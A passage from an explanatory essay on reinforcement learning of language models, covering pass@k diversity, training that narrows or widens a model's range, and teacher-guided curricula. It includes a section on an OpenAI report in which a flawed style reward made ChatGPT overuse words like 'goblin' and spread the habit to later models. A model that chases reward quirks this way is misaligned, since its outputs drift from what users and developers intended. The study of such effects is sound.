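| Groups of 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
| Groups of 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 61.7 |
| Groups of 8, reweighted | 38.6 | 70.3 | 63.3 |

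Groups of two gave nearly all of the improvement in pass@1 and raised pass@256 on mathematics above the untrained model's figure. Reinforcement learning therefore does not inevitably narrow a model's range, although every setting lost some range on the other tasks. The reweighted version gives less weight to groups in which most answers are already right, and recovers much of the lost range without drawing more samples.

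Plyusov and colleagues also trained a model on mazes with a single accepted route each, and pass@k still fell during training, so the loss of alternative solutions can't fully explain the drop. The model must have become less likely to find the only accepted route through some mazes as it improved on others.

Trying to prevent narrowing by keeping the model close to its starting point has had mixed results. Yue and colleagues added a penalty on divergence and got a much lower pass@128. Plyusov and colleagues tuned the strength of such a penalty and added it to groups of eight, and pass@256 on mathematics rose from 64.1% to 72.0%.

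Training a model only on its right answers may narrow its outputs especially strongly. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), this training raises pass@1 but reduces variety, whereas training only on penalties for wrong answers improves accuracy and preserves variety. A penalty takes probability from one wrong answer and spreads it over the alternatives. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found a weaker benefit on one Qwen model, where penalties alone only matched a standard method's pass@32.

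The token limit also affects these comparisons. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the versions their reinforcement learning started from. Where the earlier version often ran out of tokens, 82% of the change in pass@1 came from how often the model finished within the limit. Where it had enough tokens, the trained model was mainly more reliable on problems both could solve. Yang also counted problems that one model solved while the other finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. By this count, the trained models' net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four problem sets. Eight attempts are too few to measure how much range a model has lost, but the result supports the view that this training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent.

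### Training that widens the range

Some recent experiments found the opposite. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27B model that writes formal specifications for programs. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@256 from 85.7% to 96.3%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier version missed in 256 attempts, and missed only one that the earlier version solved. Its lead shrank from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the earlier version may have solved some of the 33 with more attempts.

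A model can also combine skills in ways that its training data doesn't contain. In Countdown, players use arithmetic to turn a set of numbers into a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that a 1.5B model trained on puzzles with three or four numbers solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles within 32 attempts. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that training a model on chains of three functions raised its accuracy on chains of four by 37.8 points, compared with 10.0 points for training on single functions. Generalisation therefore gives selection new variation to act on, which copying and selection alone could not produce.

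New variation can also come from another model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 such problems and then applied GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points, a much smaller loss than Plyusov and colleagues saw with groups of eight.

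Examples from a teacher help because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. A few such examples can make the first success possible, and reinforcement learning then makes success more frequent. In population genetics, immigration plays the same role when it introduces a gene variant that the local population lacks.

### ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a flawed reward whose effects spread well beyond its intended use. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors and became even more common with GPT-5.4.

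OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with the creature words.

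The habit spread beyond that personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Some of a model's outputs become training data for later models, so a habit can pass to them.

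OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions.

The replicator equation helps explain why removing the reward might not eliminate the habit. A habit with no advantage or disadvantage has a relative fitness of 1, so its expected frequency stays the same. It declines only if the filter penalises it or developers remove it from the data. OpenAI's evidence for the reward's role is strong because it compared outputs for the same tasks. The evidence that reused outputs carried the habit into GPT-5.5 is weaker because OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained on the same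 data without the creature words.

### Telling a trap from a wrong target

The goblins came from a faulty reward, which often scored an answer with a goblin above one without. This differs from a trap, where a better behaviour would earn a higher score but every small step towards it scores worse. Deleting the goblin takes a single small change, which nothing prevents once the reward is corrected.

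A falling score alone does not show that training has converged prematurely. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a 7B model's pass@1 on competitive programming rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps of training, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Training broke down after it had produced a better model, which a developer could recover if they had saved it at step 50.

With perfect copying and unlimited samples, a model that already writes the best output occasionally can't get trapped, because it doesn't need intermediate steps to reach that output. Suppose the program with both date functions changed scores highest and the model writes it once in a million attempts. Ten rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,048,576, so the program would make up 65% of the outputs. With only 1,000 draws per round, it would probably never appear. The half-changed versions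 would appear, but the filter would remove them and training would make them rarer.

Rewarding right answers can also trap a model in a weaker method. For example, a model might get 60% of problems right with a shortcut. Careful working might get only 40% right while the model is learning it, but 90% eventually. The rewards would then favour the shortcut until careful working passed 60%.

To test whether a model is trapped in a shortcut, a researcher could first score careful working with the reward used in training. If it scores lower than the shortcut, the reward is wrong. If it scores higher, the researcher could separately teach the model careful working until it is more accurate than the shortcut, then resume training with the original reward. If careful working then spreads, while ordinary runs keep returning to the shortcut, the reward was adequate but ordinary training could not get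 the model from the shortcut to careful working. The early stages of careful working should also score worse than the shortcut.

Cai and colleagues' experiment resembles this test, since a few outside examples allowed ordinary reinforcement learning to continue. But on the problems it targeted, nearly every attempt failed and earned the same reward of zero, so the model faced a plateau, where the reward gives it no guidance, rather than a valley, where the reward pushes it back.

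The other explanation to rule out is that the original run lost the better behaviour by chance during sampling. This is probably what happened if larger groups or repeated runs from the same starting model often reach that behaviour without help.
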